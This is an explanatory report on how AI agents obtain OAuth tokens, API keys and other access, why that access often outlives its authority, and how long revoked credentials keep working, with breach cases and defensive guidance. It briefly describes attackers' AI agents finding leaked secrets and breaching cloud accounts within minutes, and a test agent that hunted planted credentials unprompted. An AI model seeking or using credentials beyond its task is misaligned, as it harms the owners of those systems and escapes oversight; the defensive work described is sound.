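# Revoking an AI agent's access when its authority ends

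## How an AI agent gets access, and when its authority ends

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, using tools such as database queries, email accounts and payment systems. To use a tool, the agent needs permission from whoever controls it and proof of that permission. The agent's principal is the person or organisation whose authority it uses. Its scope consists of the actions, resources, purpose and period for which the principal gave that authority.

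An agent's credentials can keep working after its authority ends. Suppose a project closes on a Friday. The agent no longer has a reason to read the project's files, but its credential, the string of characters that opens those files, still works on Monday. Access that outlives its authority in this way is called residual access, and if it also has no current owner or purpose, it is an orphaned permission. The usual remedy is revocation, which means withdrawing a permission or credential before it would have expired. Revoking an agent's access is hard partly because somebody has to withdraw many separate things, which the agent starts to collect before its first useful action.

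### From consent to the first tool call

Much of AI agents' access to online services uses OAuth, a family of standards for letting one application act inside another on a user's behalf. Before OAuth, users gave the application their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that this gave the application far more access than it needed, and that the user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. OAuth gives each application its own credential, partly so that the user can revoke one without affecting the others.

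The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data, applies OAuth to agents. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, described MCP as the leader in adoption among such protocols. Take an invented case. A finance manager wants an agent to match supplier invoices against purchase orders until the end of the quarter, and the invoices sit behind an MCP server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), access begins like this:

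1. The agent's client software, which exchanges messages with servers, sends a request with no token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document that identifies the issuer.
2. The client contacts the issuer, which is the server that issues tokens and records their revocation. It identifies itself with a client ID, which it has from an earlier registration or obtains now.
3. The client opens a browser window, in which the manager signs in and consents. The issuer records the permission, and that record is the grant.
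4. The issuer sends a code back through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for an access token: a credential, usually short-lived, that a service accepts as proof of permission. The issuer may add a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can use to obtain new access tokens.
5. The client repeats its request with the access token attached. The server checks that the token is valid and that the issuer made it for this server and no other, and then returns the invoices.

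Some of these words have other meanings in the OAuth documents. There, the issuer is called an "authorization server", and an "authorization grant" is the credential the client hands over in step 4. An OAuth "scope" is a list of named permissions, such as permission to read files, and need not include a purpose.

Companies often put a gateway in front of their tools to check an agent's authority before a tool call goes through. South recommends that one component intercept the request and another decide, from centrally managed policies, whether to let it pass. The Model Context Protocol requires the client to send its authorization with every HTTP request, so any call can be refused. A fence is a check at the point of action that rejects anything relying on withdrawn authority. It needs current information, because a gateway that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept a token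 that the manager withdrew an hour ago. The revocation window is the time from a credential's revocation to the last request accepted with it.

The manager's consent only gives the agent access to the MCP server, which must then make its own authenticated request to the accounting system that holds the invoices. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised this second step, and that developers often build their own arrangements for it. A gateway may also exchange the agent's token for a plain key that an older service requires. By the time an invoice arrives, there may be an access token, a refresh token and a downstream key that the manager has never seen.

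Permissions can also accumulate during the work. When a call needs more than the token allows, the server returns an error that names the missing permissions, and the client can request a broader token. The Model Context Protocol's guidance is for clients to request the permissions they requested before plus those the new call needs, so that the agent doesn't lose any it still uses. As a result, a long-running agent can end up with the permissions from every stage of its work, including stages it finished weeks ago.

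### Access that takes other forms

Agents often get access without a consent screen. An API key, for example, is a fixed secret string that anyone who holds it can use. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) rated the revocation of such keys as manual and irregular, and noted that a key isn't tied to a task, a sponsor or an end date. MCP allows such credentials, because authorization is optional under the standard and tools that run as local programs should take their credentials from their environment.

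A service account is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. Companies have used service accounts for years, but for stable programs with predefined resources, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it works. An agent may also use a person's session by operating a web browser where that person is already signed in. South points out that this bypasses the controls on programmatic access and makes the agent's actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's. The agent also has no separate credential to withdraw in this case.

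A webhook is a web address that a system calls automatically when an event occurs. The accounting system might call the invoice agent whenever a new invoice comes in, so the agent keeps receiving data without requesting it. Capability metadata are records of what an agent can do, where to reach it, and which keys or permissions it has. Other systems use them to find the agent and decide whether to interact with it.

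In delegation, a principal passes authority to an agent, or one agent passes it to another. For example, the invoice agent could have a second agent chase missing purchase orders. The second agent would then hold its own credential, issued based on the consent the manager gave to the first agent.

### The events that end authority

The invoice agent's authority can end when it finishes its task, because the quarter is over and the last invoice has been matched, or when the company closes the project the task belonged to. It can also end when the agent's purpose changes, for example if the manager starts using it for cash-flow forecasts, which nobody approved. It can end when the principal leaves, when the contract with the vendor that runs the agent ends, or when a newer agent replaces it. Finally, it can end when someone suspects that an outsider has obtained the agent's credentials.

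Surapani and colleagues give a longer list of reasons to revoke access, including some with no counterpart among human staff, such as a change of prompt or underlying model, corrupted memory, and an abnormal pattern of calls. Presumably this is because the principal approved a particular configuration, and a different model with different instructions is no longer quite what the principal approved. Surapani and colleagues also warn that an agent's set of tools can drift. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any new code, and they would require fresh approval for each addition.

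An agent's authority can end in the middle of a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report and queues it for delivery. If the recipient's details change or the approver reconsiders before the report is sent, the approval may no longer hold, even though every credential is still valid.

Few of these events automatically trigger the removal of an agent's access. By contrast, when an employee resigns, the personnel department records a leaving date, and software that uses SCIM, a protocol for synchronising accounts between systems, passes the change on to the applications where the employee had permissions. This works because there is one authoritative record, it changes on a known day, and other systems already depend on it.

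A finished task usually produces no such record, or none that the issuer receives. Surapani and colleagues observe that an OAuth permission to read files does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant set of documents or an expiry on completion. The invoice agent's grant can therefore stay the same after the last invoice is matched. The end of a vendor contract is recorded, but typically in the procurement department's files. A change of purpose may be known only to the manager, and a suspected compromise depends on somebody's judgement.

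*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that agents may continue to operate long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens more important. Unless the issuer limits them, the refresh tokens that keep an agent working through a three-week job will also let it obtain new access tokens after the job has ended.

Existing processes should catch the departure of an agent's principal, but they may only settle who is responsible for the agent. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, assigns every agent identity a human sponsor who, as Microsoft describes the role, can determine whether the agent is still needed. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, when a sponsor leaves, the service automatically reassigns the sponsorship to that person's manager. This keeps somebody accountable, as intended, but does not itself end the agent's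 access. The new sponsor may never have heard of the agents, since they "silently transfer" unless the company sets up notifications, as Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns.

Microsoft also offers policies that automatically deactivate an agent after a set period of inactivity, and a company can set an expiry date when it grants an agent access. But inactivity is a poor measure of whether a job is finished. If the invoice agent still checks for new invoices every hour after the quarter has closed, it counts as active. People still largely decide whether an agent is needed, and in May 2026 Microsoft staff told customers that such reviews were "handled manually", with more automation planned (Microsoft, 2026). South describes a draft extension of SCIM that would give agents their own entries, with owners and group memberships, so that the systems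 that remove departing employees' access could remove agents' access too. As of that paper, in October 2025, the work was experimental.

### Cancelling, expiry, revocation, suspension and deprovisioning

People use "turning off an agent" for at least five different acts, each of which leaves something different behind.

| Act | What it ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a task | The agent's current work | All of its credentials and permissions |
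| Letting a credential expire | One credential, on a date fixed in advance | The refresh token, the grant, other credentials |
| Revoking a credential or grant | That credential or permission, before its expiry date | Requests already submitted, the agent's registration, other credentials |
| Suspending the agent | Its ability to sign in and obtain tokens, for the time being | Its identity and its records, ready for reactivation |
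| Deprovisioning the agent | Its identity, with the registrations, permissions and trust relationships attached to it | Records of what it did |

The expiry of an access token does not by itself end an agent's access. In the sequence Hardt describes, a client whose access token has expired gets an error, presents its refresh token to the issuer and receives a new access token, all without involving the user. Expiry does limit how long a stolen copy of the access token is useful.

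Cancelling an agent's task and revoking its access are separate actions, and neither accomplishes the other. An agent that stops work on command still holds its tokens. If it has already sent a payment request, withdrawing its token does not recall the payment. Zhou and Zhang write that preventing the effect of a submitted request takes coordination with the service executing it.

Suspension is the reversible option, useful during an investigation. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes two ways to do it. An administrator can disable a single agent identity, which then cannot receive tokens or authenticate but stays in the directory with its metadata. The administrator can also block token issuance to all agent identities in the organisation at once, though Microsoft advises running the policy in report-only mode first to see what it would affect. The same page notes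 that some agents from earlier versions of Microsoft's products exist only as ordinary application accounts, without an agent identity, so a block aimed at agent identities would presumably miss them.

Deprovisioning is the removal of an agent's identity together with its registrations, permissions and trust relationships. South argues that it must be kept separate from revocation, because an agent that has only lost its credentials may keep its registration and the trust that other systems place in it, "a dormant but persistent threat". The argument is based on design rather than a count of incidents, and the OAuth rules support it. Hardt describes how a client can obtain access tokens through a user's consent, or on its own behalf using only the credentials from its registration. If a client of the second kind has its access token revoked but keeps its registration, it can request another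 token.

South proposes that a company start deprovisioning an agent at its central identity system, which would delete the agent's identity and invalidate its credentials. The system would then notify every other organisation or service that trusts it, so that they can remove the agent from their access lists. Someone also has to transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned.

Surapani and colleagues describe four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. The invoice agent would be registered once the company had recorded its owner, its operator, the tools it may call and the policies that apply to it, and active once it could use those tools. A suspended agent can become active again. Retirement is final and should include deprovisioning. Revoking a single token need not change the agent's state, since an active agent can lose a token and get a replacement within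 the same minute. No state covers an agent whose job is over but whose sponsor has not noticed, so it stays recorded as active until somebody changes the entry.

The last state is "retired" rather than "deleted" because Surapani and colleagues want the audit records to survive, so that nobody can later deny what the agent did or on whose authority. South, however, wants the identity and all its entitlements permanently purged. Both demands can be met if the surviving record cannot be used to gain access. The invoice agent's name may stay in the logs for years, provided that no issuer will give it a token and no service still has it on an access list.

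## How much access is left behind, and the harm it does

Companies often don't record that an agent's job is over, so nobody can count leftover agents from their records. The companies that published figures in 2026 measured things that are easier to observe: how long ago an agent last ran, whether anyone ever used it, and what developers say they do with its credentials after a task. These measures only roughly indicate how much access is left behind, and all of the companies sell products for the problem they measured.

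### What the 2026 figures count

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook. Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used non-expiring keys or tokens embedded in their configuration. The published figures don't include how many of the dormant agents hold such keys.

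An agent that hasn't run in 60 days may still be needed. If the invoice agent ran only once a quarter, it would look dormant for about a month before each run, even though the manager still wanted it. But quarterly schedules can't easily explain a figure as high as 76%. Even in a sample made up entirely of quarterly agents, only about a third would look dormant on any given day if they ran on different dates. To reach 76%, they would have to run at about the same time, and Arrakis would have to check shortly beforehand.

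The 180-day figure is more reliable, because an agent that runs every quarter is never idle that long. An agent that runs once a year is past the 180-day mark for about half the year, but annual agents would have to make up most of the sample to produce 44%. So 44% is probably the better estimate of the share of agents that Arrakis's customers have abandoned. It still doesn't measure residual access, since an agent can be idle while fully authorised, or active without authorisation.

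It's also hard to know whether the figure holds for other companies. Firms that pay for agent security may manage their agents better than most, or they may have bought it because they were managing them badly. The percentages are also shares of agents rather than companies, so one customer with many old experiments could shift them considerably.

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that, among the company's customers, 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had gone unused since their creation but still had active access. Employees build these assistants on platforms such as OpenAI's custom GPTs or Microsoft Copilot and connect them to company systems, often without involving engineers or security staff.

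The two-thirds figure covers only agentic chatbots, and never-used chatbots make up at most about a fifth of all the agents Token Security counted among its customers. This is because 68.6% of those agents are local agents, which run on an employee's computer with that employee's permissions, leaving at most 31.4% that could be agentic chatbots. Token Security gives no sample size, and no minimum age for the chatbots, so one built yesterday may count the same as one abandoned a year ago.

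A never-used chatbot has access for work that never started. Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that companies treat these agents as disposable experiments, and that access is granted implicitly when someone builds the chatbot, outside the normal review. The access can still do harm, because anyone who can open a chatbot can use whatever access it has, and Token Security found that 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to everyone in the organisation.

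In a survey by 1Password, which sells password management software, 40% of developers said they give AI agents persistent access, meaning access that nobody revokes when a task is complete (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). The survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security, and half were developers or engineers.

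If that is 40% of all the developers, it comes to about 200 people. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* adds that 46% of the developers run agents in production, only about 30 more than those 200. The two groups may not fully overlap, because some of the 200 may be thinking of coding assistants on their own machines. Persistent access can also be the right choice. An agent that sorts support tickets all day, for example, shouldn't lose its access after each ticket. The practice reported by the 40% creates residual access if nobody removes the access later, and a survey can't show how often it is removed.

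In 1Password's survey, 34% of all 1,000 respondents said their company had failed to rotate credentials or had left them active longer than intended. The question covered every kind of non-human identity, including ordinary scripts and service accounts. But people have some reason to leave a working credential alone, since 38% reported outages or delays from problems such as expired or revoked credentials. One network administrator told 1Password that an agent with an expired credential had caused a major outage, which took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did.

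None of these companies reports testing whether the old credentials still worked. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, did test leaked secrets of all kinds, not just agents' credentials. In January 2026 it retried secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. People who leak secrets may be slower than average to replace them, but these owners also had an unusually good reason to revoke theirs, because the secrets had been exposed.

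### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an intruder used tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. Google's threat intelligence group described the thefts in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The first entry below comes from *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE, and the others come from Google's report.

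- March to June: intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform. Salesloft later confirmed this, and that they had stolen the OAuth tokens connecting Drift to its customers' applications.
- 8 August to at least 18 August: the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, including customer accounts, support cases and user records. It then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services.
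- 9 August: the intruder used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
- 20 August: Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
- 28 August: Google confirmed the theft of the Drift Email tokens. It revoked them, disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

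*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), written for the security company Darktrace, cites Google's figure of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. So many were exposed because each customer had connected Drift to its own systems, and an intruder who got into Salesloft could take the tokens for all of them, even if no customer had made a mistake. Google did not say that the intruder had taken data from all 700.

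The revocation on 20 August came two days after the last theft that Google dated. It closed Drift's route into Salesforce, but it didn't disable any passwords or keys the intruder had found in the exported data. Their owners had to replace those one by one. Foulger also reports that the intruder created at least one new user account in early September, which would have let them keep access without the stolen tokens, though little activity followed.

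Google addressed its advice to Drift's customers, most of whom were presumably still using the product, so not all of these tokens were orphaned. SpyCloud, a security company that received notice of possible access to its Salesforce data, may be an exception. It wrote that it "was previously a customer of Salesloft & Drift". If SpyCloud left before August, a connection it no longer needed had exposed its data. But Cyber Daily dates a SpyCloud statement on the incident to 1 September, two weeks after the thefts, so SpyCloud might also have left because of them. The first reading is more natural, but it rests on one ambiguous sentence.

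### A key that outlived its project

A November 2026 breach at the security company Barracuda is a much clearer case of leftover access. Kjoelen (2026), writing for Barracuda in *Forty-four hours*, explains that the company had given an outside AI vendor a cloud access key and did not retire it when the work ended. In October, someone broke into the vendor's development environment and apparently found the key there.

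The intruder first used the key at 04:33 UTC on 1 November. By its last recorded activity, late the next evening, it had reached about ten cloud accounts, using each credential it found to get to the next system, and had left itself a way back in. Its methods matched those of ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. Some of the accounts helped run a monitoring service for Barracuda's customers, according to *Hackers accessed Barracuda's cloud* (Cimpanu, 2026). Barracuda found no evidence that the intruder had obtained those customers' credentials, but told some of them to replace them as a precaution.

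It makes no difference whether the vendor had used the key for an agent, a script or a person. The key still worked after the project ended, when Barracuda could have cancelled it without interrupting the vendor's work.

In another case, a theft should have ended the authority. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that someone used stolen Microsoft credentials to publish malicious software packages in mid-May 2026. About a month later, apparently the same intruder used the same credentials to plant malware in 73 of Microsoft's code repositories. Outside researchers claim that Microsoft had never replaced the credentials. In the statement TechRadar quotes, Microsoft said only that it had temporarily removed some repositories, had notified a small number of customers and was still investigating.

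It is unclear how often leftover credentials contribute to breaches in general. The 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report, as quoted by 1Password, found credential abuse in 39% of breaches, more than any other action it tracked. Many of those breaches presumably involved credentials that were in daily use when someone stole them.

### Why unused access is worse than access in use

Two agents might have identical access to a company's invoices, though one matches invoices every day and the other finished its job last quarter. A thief who stole either agent's credential would get the same data, but the company has more reason to worry about the finished agent's.

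The finished agent's credential no longer does anything useful, so even a small risk of theft is too much. With the working agent, the manager can weigh that risk against the hours the agent saves. The best argument for keeping the finished agent's credential is that something else might depend on it, and the 38% who reported outages or delays suggest this is a reasonable worry. That is a reason to check what depends on the credential. If nothing does, the company can revoke it without losing anything.

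The finished agent may also have no owner. "Nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it," Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, told Help Net Security. An owner matters most when a warning arrives. When Google told Drift's customers to review every connected application, a company that had dropped Drift a year earlier might not have realised that the warning applied to it, while one that still used Drift probably had somebody who knew what the agent was connected to.

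Misuse of an abandoned agent's access can also be hard to notice. Foulger describes how Darktrace spotted one of the Drift intrusions when an account signed in through Drift from an unusual address while its user was active somewhere else. This worked because Darktrace could compare the sign-in with the account's normal activity. An abandoned agent has no recent activity, and nobody who can say whether a sudden request is legitimate.

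An unused credential can be easier to monitor, since any use is suspicious, if the company knows it should be unused and has set an alarm on it. But a company that knows this can usually just revoke the credential. Barracuda evidently had no working alarm. Cimpanu reports that the company learned of the breach on 4 November, two days after the intruder's last recorded activity. It heard from the vendor and from an engineer who noticed something odd on their own account.

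### Five minutes from search to theft

Leftover credentials were a problem long before AI agents, but attackers can now use agents to find and use them. In early November 2026, Microsoft described a case in which an attacker's agent searched public code on GitHub, found a secret that an application used to sign in, and signed in with it. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing keys and passwords. According to Help Net Security, some of the agent's requests failed at first, and it corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help.

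The five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. Accounts differ on the software involved. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) links the case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

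Other cases suggest that such speed is not unusual. The security company Sysdig observed an intruder use language models to get from exposed cloud keys to full administrative control in under ten minutes, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. Google's researchers described an intruder who went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. Some ARTEX intrusions took longer, at under three hours from first targeting to privileged access, according to the FBI.

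The five minutes in Microsoft's case began when the agent started searching. The secret may have been public for months by then, so the owner could have had much longer to revoke it. But searching is also getting easier. GitGuardian gave an agent a simulated code repository with nine planted credentials, and in every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials. One of the keys it found had been deleted from the current version of the code but remained in the file's history, and a key deleted this way keeps working until someone revokes it.

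If a company revokes leaked credentials in a weekly maintenance slot, a leaked credential will stay active for three and a half days on average. That might be soon enough against an intruder who needs weeks to find the credential and work out what it opens, but it is about a thousand times too slow against one who needs five minutes. Even an hour would be too long. Automated detection can also be held up when a person has to approve the response. In one of the Drift intrusions, the intruder sent its export request within a minute of signing in. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account but had to wait for a person to confirm.

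Faster revocation still limits the damage, as it would have at Barracuda, where the intruder was active for nearly two days. But to prevent the theft altogether, a company has to remove the credential before anyone finds it. That is difficult when an agent needs the credential for its daily work. Barracuda no longer needed its key, and if the company had cancelled it when the vendor finished its work, the copy that the intruder apparently found in October would not have worked.

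## Revoking tokens and keys, and how long they keep working

Barracuda could have cancelled its key as soon as the vendor's work ended, but cancelling a credential doesn't always stop it working at once. The issuer can record the cancellation in seconds, but every service that accepts the credential also has to act on that record. That may take anything from a few seconds to an hour or more, depending on how the service checks credentials.

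### Asking the issuer to revoke a token

The standard method for OAuth tokens is RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). It lets client software tell the issuer that it no longer needs a token, for example because the user has logged out or uninstalled the application. If the invoice agent's client used it after matching the last invoice, the exchange would go like this:

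1. The client sends an encrypted web request to the issuer's revocation address. The request contains the token, the client's own identification and, optionally, a hint about whether the token is an access token or a refresh token.
2. The issuer checks who the client is and whether it issued the token to that client. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
3. The issuer invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, other tokens from the same grant.
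4. The issuer replies with status code 200, the web's general code for success.

The outcome of step 3 depends on which token the client sent. Every issuer that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens. If an issuer can also revoke access tokens, it should invalidate all the access tokens from the same grant when asked to revoke a refresh token. An issuer asked to revoke an access token may also revoke the matching refresh token, but doesn't have to. The invoice agent's client should therefore send the refresh token. If it sent only the access token, the agent might be able to use the refresh token to get a new one a second later.

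Some issuers can't revoke access tokens, so revoking the agent's refresh token leaves its current access token working until it expires. Tokens that the agent obtained for other agents may also keep working.

The client has to include the token in the request. If the company wipes the agent's server before revoking the token, it destroys its own copy and can no longer use this method, though any stolen copy would still work. The company would then have to revoke the grant through the issuer's own controls, which Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for but don't define. It would also need those controls if it no longer trusted the agent's client to send the request. API keys are easier in this respect. An administrator can delete an AWS access key without having its secret part, for example, because the key has a separate identifier that isn't secret.

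A reply of 200 doesn't prove that the issuer revoked a working token, because the issuer also sends it when the token was invalid to begin with. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the client couldn't do anything useful with an error, and that the token it sent doesn't work anyway. But the client may have sent the wrong string. If a script cuts off the last character of the token, the issuer finds no such token and replies 200, while the real token keeps working. The reply also doesn't show which other tokens the issuer invalidated.

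An issuer that can't revoke access tokens returns an error that identifies the problem. If the issuer returns code 503 (service unavailable), the client must assume the token still exists and may try again later.

A revocation may not take effect everywhere at once. The standard calls for immediate invalidation, but Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that some servers may receive the change later than others. They ask implementers to keep this delay short but set no maximum.

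### How services check a token

A self-contained token carries its permissions, expiry date and other details, along with the issuer's signature. A service can verify all of this without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But nothing in the token changes when the issuer revokes it, so the service will accept it until it expires, unless the issuer has a separate way to send revocation notices to services or gateways. RFC 7009 mentions such notices but doesn't standardise them.

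A service can instead check each token with the issuer, using the method defined in RFC 7662, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). The service sends the token to the issuer, which replies with a short record. Its only required field, "active", is either true or false. Before answering "true", the issuer must run every applicable check, such as whether the token has expired, whether it has been revoked and whether it is valid at the service that is asking. If the answer is "false", the issuer shouldn't give a reason, to avoid disclosing its internal state, so a mistyped token gets the same answer as a revoked one.

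If a service asks the issuer about a token on every request, an agent making ten requests a second generates 36,000 queries an hour. To reduce this load, Richer lets services cache the answer, which means storing it and reusing it for a while. With a five-minute cache, the service would send 12 queries an hour, but it could keep accepting a revoked token until the cached answer expired. Richer forbids services from keeping an answer past the token's stated expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive systems turn caching off.

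### Calculating the revocation window

Suppose the invoice agent has a self-contained access token that lasts 60 minutes, and the manager revokes it at minute 10. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time can accept it for 50 more minutes. In general, if a token's lifetime is *L* and its age at revocation is *a*, such a service can accept it for up to *L* − *a* after revocation.

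A service that checks tokens with the issuer can keep accepting a revoked token for up to the cache time *c* plus the propagation delay *p*. For example, if *c* is five minutes, *p* is one minute, and the manager revokes the token at 12:00, the service could accept it until almost 12:06. This happens if, just before 12:01, the service queries one of the issuer's servers that hasn't received the update. The server answers that the token is active, and the service reuses that answer for five minutes. The token stops working sooner if it expires within that time.

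| How the service checks the token | Longest revocation window | A 60-minute token revoked at minute 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry date only | *L* − *a* | 50 minutes |
| With the issuer, answers cached for 5 minutes | *c* + *p* | 5 minutes plus the propagation delay |
| With the issuer, on every request | *p* | The propagation delay only |

These limits apply to one access token of known age. When a company revokes a whole grant, it may not know when the agent last renewed its token. If the agent renewed it just before the revocation, a self-contained token has almost the full 60 minutes left. The agent might even renew it after the revocation, through a server that hasn't received the update. It is therefore safest to assume that access could last for *L* + *p*, which is a little over an hour here. If the company revokes only the access token and the refresh token still works,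 this limit doesn't hold, because the agent can keep getting new access tokens.

A service can use different checks for different actions. Richer's method also works with self-contained tokens, so a gateway could verify the signature when the agent reads an invoice and query the issuer, without a cache, before the agent makes a payment. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking authority at every tool call, reads included, rather than relying on a broad credential issued at the start. In the Drift thefts, the intruder did most of the damage by copying data, which is a good reason not to treat reads as harmless. A company that can't run a fresh check on every read could still require one for bulk exports.

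### Deleted keys that still work

An API key often has no expiry date, so a revoked key works until the provider's servers stop accepting it. Customers can't see how long that takes. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports the security company Aikido's measurements of this delay for Google's API keys. In each of ten trials over two days, the researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes.

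Revoked keys kept working for between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The researchers repeated some of the work a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network problem. The trials used keys with access to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, but keys for other services, such as Google Maps, behaved the same way.

The share of requests that succeeded fell unevenly after the keys were deleted. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Leon attributes this to the deletion reaching Google's servers at different times, so that the result depends on which server handles the request.

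In five more trials, the researchers sent requests from three Google data-centre regions at once. In the first minute of the first trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from South-East Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. Leon couldn't determine the cause from outside Google.

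One rejected request is therefore poor evidence that a key has stopped working. At a 22% success rate, a working key would fail ten times in a row about 8% of the time if requests were independent. Such runs of failures are probably more common in practice, because consecutive requests may reach the same server.

Ten trials can't establish the longest time a deleted key might keep working, and Leon notes that a higher rate of requests might have revealed longer windows. He advises companies to assume that deleting a Google API key takes 30 minutes, and to watch for requests that succeed with the key during that time. That is about seven minutes more than the longest window he saw, which seems a sensible margin, though a key could still work for longer.

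Google did not warn its customers about the delay. The dialog box for deleting a key stated that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests", and Google Cloud's *Creating and managing API keys* also states that a deleted key can't be used. When a program deletes a key, Google eventually returns a "done" message with the time of deletion. Aikido's results suggest that this message, like the 200 code for OAuth tokens, confirms that the issuer has updated its records, not that every server now rejects the key.

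Aikido also tested two other kinds of Google credential, though Leon doesn't say how many trials it ran. A newer type of Gemini key stopped working about one minute after deletion, and service-account keys stopped after about five seconds. Leon concludes that Google could revoke its older keys faster too. That seems likely, although the older keys may depend on systems that are harder to change.

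Google at first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix" because it considered the delay a known property of the system and not a security issue. It reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a P0 bug, a label for the most urgent faults. There appears to be no public report that Google has since shortened the delay for the older keys.

However, Google has been replacing those keys for Gemini because of a different problem. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* reports that keys companies had made public for services like Maps could unexpectedly gain access to Gemini. According to a copy of Google's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), Gemini would reject unrestricted older keys from 19 June 2026 and all older keys from September. Truffle Security confirmed the June change but described the September one as still to come.

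AI Studio, where developers create Gemini keys, now issues only the newer type, according to a reply apparently from Google's staff in the Google developer forum thread *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*. Keys of this type took about a minute to stop working in Aikido's test. The change should therefore make the revocation window much shorter for agents that use Gemini, but it doesn't shorten it for agents that use older keys for Maps or for BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service.

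AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a shorter delay. Leon cites the researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS access keys kept working for about four seconds. In that time, someone with a deleted key could obtain access that would continue after the key stopped working. *Troubleshoot IAM*, AWS's guide to its identity and permissions service, explains that changes take time to travel between servers and regions, and that caching can add to the delay. It advises customers to verify that a change has spread before production work depends on it, but doesn't state how long that takes.

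Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes a standard under which every leaked credential should be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". By Aikido's figures, Google's service-account keys stop working within a minute of deletion, the newer Gemini keys take about a minute, and the older keys take much longer. The proposed sixty seconds start only when somebody finds the leak, so the standard wouldn't help with a key that has been public for months without anyone noticing.

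Companies may also hesitate to revoke a key because other software uses it. In October 2026, after a security incident at Railway, a software hosting company, some customers had to replace Google service-account keys that might have leaked. Disabling the whole service account can stop access immediately, but it interrupts everything that uses the account, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026). Railway advised customers to replace the suspect key and restart the services that needed it.

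Google lets customers restore an ordinary API key within 30 days of deleting it. This makes it less risky to delete an old agent's key when nobody is sure whether something still depends on it, but it also means the company should control who can restore keys during those 30 days.

### Whether short expiry makes revocation unnecessary

Revoking a token that lasts only five minutes shortens its life by five minutes at most, and by two and a half on average if the revocation comes at a random point. Expiry doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a job is over, and it applies to every copy of the token, including copies the company doesn't know about. It can also be quicker than deleting a key, since a deleted Google key typically kept working for 16 minutes.

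This argument works well for short jobs. If an agent needs three minutes to produce a report, it can have a five-minute token and no refresh token. The token stops working after five minutes, so no one has to remember to revoke it.

Relying on short-lived tokens works less well for the invoice agent, which would need a refresh token to keep working for a whole quarter. The agent could then keep renewing its access until the refresh token expired or somebody revoked the token or the grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore present short-lived tokens as a way to limit how long a revoked token stays in use, and they still require issuers to support revoking refresh tokens.

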